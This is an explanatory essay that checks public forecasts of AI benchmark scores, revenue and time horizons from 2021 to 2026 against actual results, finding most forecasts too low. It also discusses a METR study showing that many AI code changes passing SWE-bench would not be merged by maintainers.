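People have publicly forecast benchmark scores since 2021, long enough to check many of the forecasts against results. Most were too low, some by a wide margin, though a large survey's forecasts for 2025 were close on several benchmarks.

### The first contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. They gave a probability distribution for June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results:

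| Benchmark | Forecast for June 30, 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecast for MATH was 38 points too low. Forecasters had expected the best score to be just above 50% in 2025, but it reached that level in 2022.

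The miss was this large only because Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, reached 50.3% on June 30 itself. The day before, the record was about 7%, and the same forecast would have been about six points too high. Because records can jump like this, it is fairer to judge a forecaster's whole distribution than the central estimate. Hypermind's forecasters did badly by that standard too, since the MATH and MMLU results were both in the far tails of their distributions.

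Hypermind's software was partly responsible because it limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought a wider limit would have had a 40% chance of bringing the MMLU result inside the 90% interval. He thought the MATH result would almost certainly have stayed an outlier. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a separate forecast without this limit. The 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

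Forecasters could have learned from other benchmarks that scores can rise quickly. One reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that the record on LAMBADA, a language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release. Researchers had tried few systems on MATH by 2021, so forecasters should have allowed for a much wider range of scores.

Forecasts for the following year were better. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, which he scored in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH record of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU record was at the 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better than him. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Their median MMLU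 forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing systems would already give 74.2%.

The rules of the question also affected the result. The paper that set the MATH record described another method that gained about ten more points, but that method's training data broke the rules. Six weeks after the deadline, a paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run code, which the rules treated as a calculator and did not allow. A forecaster who predicted 80% could therefore have missed the official result despite judging the technology correctly.

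Some people also knew the answer in advance. One forecaster learned GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public did and did not forecast it. Forecasters who rely on published records are always at a disadvantage to people with such early access.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament looked further ahead. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of its 172 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. On four AI questions, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

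| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. All four outcomes reflect the same rapid progress in language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be.

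Outdated information explains part of the superforecasters' record. According to Steinhardt, their first-round 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, although Minerva had reached 50.3% at about the time they answered. They raised their forecasts in the second round.

The superforecasters may also expect less change in general, which helped them on other subjects. For example, their median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram, which was closer to the actual $7.50 than the experts' median of $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

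Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The no-change rule scored well because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. It would have failed badly on AI benchmarks, so the trend rule is the useful comparison there.

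### The 2025 survey

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025. The 421 respondents came mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, and were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

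Epoch AI analysed the results with the organisers. Five of the questions were about benchmarks related to AI research:

| Benchmark | Score before the forecast | After o3's announcement | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
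| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the forecasts were off by an average of 10 points. Assuming no change from the latest scores would have been off by an average of 30 points, so the forecasters knew something about the pace of progress.

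The two closest forecasts were partly lucky. On FrontierMath, people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 were about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high, so the median of the whole group fell between the two. The starting score of 24% also came from OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI, whose tests decided the final result, had a highest score of 18.7% for o3. On RE-Bench, the result was Gemini 3 Pro's score. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, but nobody had tested them.

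Cybench was the clearest miss. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks, and the standard error on that score is about six points, so chance can't explain a 20-point forecasting error. Epoch AI read the forecasters' few dozen explanations and found two likely causes. Some forecasters said the tasks were hard but didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected companies to withhold high scores, because an AI that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. That expectation was reasonable but turned out to be wrong.

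Forecasters expected a high score on SWE-bench Verified because reasoning models suited the tasks, companies were optimising for the benchmark, and scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI found these arguments broadly right and was puzzled that the record stayed near 81%. The record had reached 97% by September 2026, so the forecasters were wrong mainly about the timing.

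The organisers updated the SWE-bench score several weeks after the survey opened, but a few forecasters still reasoned from 55% instead of 71.7%. Because the median forecast was too high, their mistake brought it closer to the actual score. Errors won't always cancel like this. Someone who expects a gain of 15 points and starts from the old score will predict 70%, which is less than models had already achieved.

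Several forecasts for RE-Bench were above its estimated maximum score of 1.82. The forecasters may have doubted that estimate, but Epoch AI suspects from their explanations that they never considered it.

About a third of the participants also gave 80% intervals. If these were well calibrated, about 80% of them would contain the result. The share that did was 87% each for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench, an average of 81%. That is very good calibration, but everyone was forecasting the same five outcomes, so the average could easily have been different in another year.

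### A forecast from fitted curves

A month or two after the survey, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) forecast scores on three of the same benchmarks with a statistical method. The method fits a straight line to the Chatbot Arena ratings of the best models over time, then fits an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. In an earlier test of six methods on older data from 38 models, this method had a typical error of 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates.

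The table compares their forecasts for January 2026 with the survey medians. The results shown are those used to resolve the survey's questions at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Fitted curves | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the first two benchmarks, the curves and the crowd made almost the same forecasts and errors. On RE-Bench, the crowd did much better than the fitted curve, which relied on eight models that METR had tested without much effort to improve their harness. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their method did not account for reasoning models and might be too cautious. Their best guess was that AI would reach a score of 1, the human reference, in December 2026, but Gemini 3 Pro passed it a year earlier. Their 95% interval for that date, August 2025 to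 May 2033, contained the right answer but was too wide to be much help in planning.

For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, those forecasts assumed the best available harness. With a simple harness, the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 54%, which is 33 points lower. That difference is larger than the error in either method. Scoring the 54% forecast fairly would require running later models in the same simple harness.

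### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and its questions have gone out of date quickly. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. However, according to one reader, the set had only 15 problems, and no earlier model had solved more than one. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the forecast for 2026 was too low by about three problems.

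In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed many such forecasts, including those Todd made as a member of the panel. In August 2025 Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The record was 94% by September 2026. Corrections to the benchmark's faulty problems probably account for some of the difference, but not most of it. Todd blames two mistakes. The first was often forecasting halfway between the old trend and the previous year's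 faster one, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. The second was not fully appreciating that near the bottom of the scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast, also overestimated it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the scenario's quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted speed, which they revised to about 75% in July. At 75%, a development predicted to take a year would take 16 months.

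The AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026 with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* includes questions on benchmark scores, revenue, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion. The questions run until December 31, so none of the year-end figures is final. One question is about the doubling time of METR's time horizon. On *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a Manifold betting market on the same question, early odds were spread almost evenly over four ranges below 4.5 months, with 17% on 3.5 to 4 months. METR's November figure of 3.6 months is in that range, but it would count only if the organisers accept the new tasks as a successor to the old ones.

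Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published detailed forecasts for 2026 in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January:

| Measure at the end of 2026 | Cotra's median | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 24 hours | About a working week (November) |
| Best ECI score | 169 | 173 (early December) |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $100 billion for the first two alone (July) |

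The ECI forecast practically extended the trend, starting from 154 and rising 15.5 points a year, and it missed by about three months' progress. The error in the time horizon forecast looks much worse but is about the same size when measured in months of progress. If a working week is 40 hours and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it takes less than three months to grow from 24 hours to 40.

### Scores and revenue

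The 2025 forecasters did well on benchmarks, but their record on the effects of AI was mixed. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the 80% intervals contained the result, the lowest share for any question.

An outdated baseline again caused part of the error. The survey gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline and removed about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold.

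The gap in accuracy between benchmark and revenue forecasts is smaller when errors are measured in months. If revenue grew at a steady rate during 2025, it passed the forecast of $16 billion about five months before the end of the year. If Cybench scores followed a logistic curve, they passed the forecast of 62% about six months early. Revenue has no ceiling, so the same error in timing makes a revenue forecast look much worse. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. According to Todd, it forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

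Forecasters also misjudged other effects, overestimating some and underestimating others. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and it did. Many had doubted that a model could give much help to people without expert training.

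Forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what those scores will mean for jobs or safety, so accurate score forecasts don't show whose longer-term view is right. People who expected AI to surpass workers by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100.

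### Would maintainers accept the code?

A more direct test is to give work that passes a benchmark to the people who would have to use it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a software project, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written changes, without telling them who had written each one.

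Maintainers don't always agree about good code, so METR also had them review 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's solutions to 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 points below their benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which a developer could fix fairly easily. Others broke other parts of the software or failed to solve the problem.

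The study doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Human developers usually get comments and revise their work, while the models had one attempt. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the gap may be quite different now.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that SWE-bench's tests also reject some valid solutions, because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change. METR found this on only one of the 27 tasks where maintainers reviewed failed solutions. With so few tasks, the true rate could be several times higher, but the correction would have to be large to close a 24-point gap.

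Forecasters most need to know whether the gap between test scores and acceptance is growing, because a growing gap would make benchmark progress increasingly misleading, while a constant one would only delay the date at which AI code becomes acceptable. METR found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When only models that had led the field at release were included, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects acceptance rose faster than test scores. The gap itself is well established for these models, but there is little evidence that it was widening.

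### Early warning, or only what is easy to check?

The best evidence that benchmarks can give early warning comes from mathematics. In a survey at the end of 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. Over the next year, FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to about 40%, which gave anyone following them reason to abandon a date in the 2050s. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

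But even people who watched the scores closely gave them too little weight and didn't draw that conclusion. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027, partly because solving problems with known answers seemed very different from having new ideas.

AI soon began to affect mathematicians' work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that mathematicians acknowledged using AI in 4% of new preprints in April 2026 and 25% in August. Some of this increase may be because they became more open about using AI, but in 6% of the August preprints they credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

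In software, high benchmark scores took longer to translate into useful work. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down, at a time when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. A year later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described an explosion in the usefulness and popularity of coding agents. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that OpenAI had merged into its public Codex project up to June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer over 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated those hours, and OpenAI's own project is not typical, but maintainers had accepted all of this code.

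Critics can reply that answers in mathematics and software are easy to check, so scores there may rise quickly without similar progress in work that requires judgment. Epoch AI makes this point about RE-Bench, whose tasks give fast feedback and involve little parallel work, unlike research at a company with millions of lines of code.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 included five practical tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year and five harder ones that it probably would not. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checked them in August. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of the forecast. Several AI systems had perfect scores at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and Cotra judged that AI had also met, in spirit, the harder goal of producing a publishable paper. Progress in video and logistics was only roughly on track. It was unclear whether an AI could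 organise a child's birthday party, and organising a wedding for 100 guests was still well out of reach.

This pattern supports the critics, but it rests on only ten tasks, all judged by one person. It also shows only a difference in pace, and the critics' argument requires more than that. Cotra thought AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted overall, and no category was clearly behind. Cotra also pointed out that the tasks were easy to specify, which favours AI.

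Benchmark trends are therefore a good early warning for work with checkable results, and recent forecasters would have done better to trust them more. For other work, the trends are a reason to pay attention but not a sufficient basis for predicting a date. Epoch AI reports that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task, and considers it an open question how well training on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. More forecasts like Cotra's would help answer that question. People could register forecasts for work that needs human judges alongside forecasts of benchmark scores, then compare the errors in months to see whether the gap between the two kinds of progress is growing.
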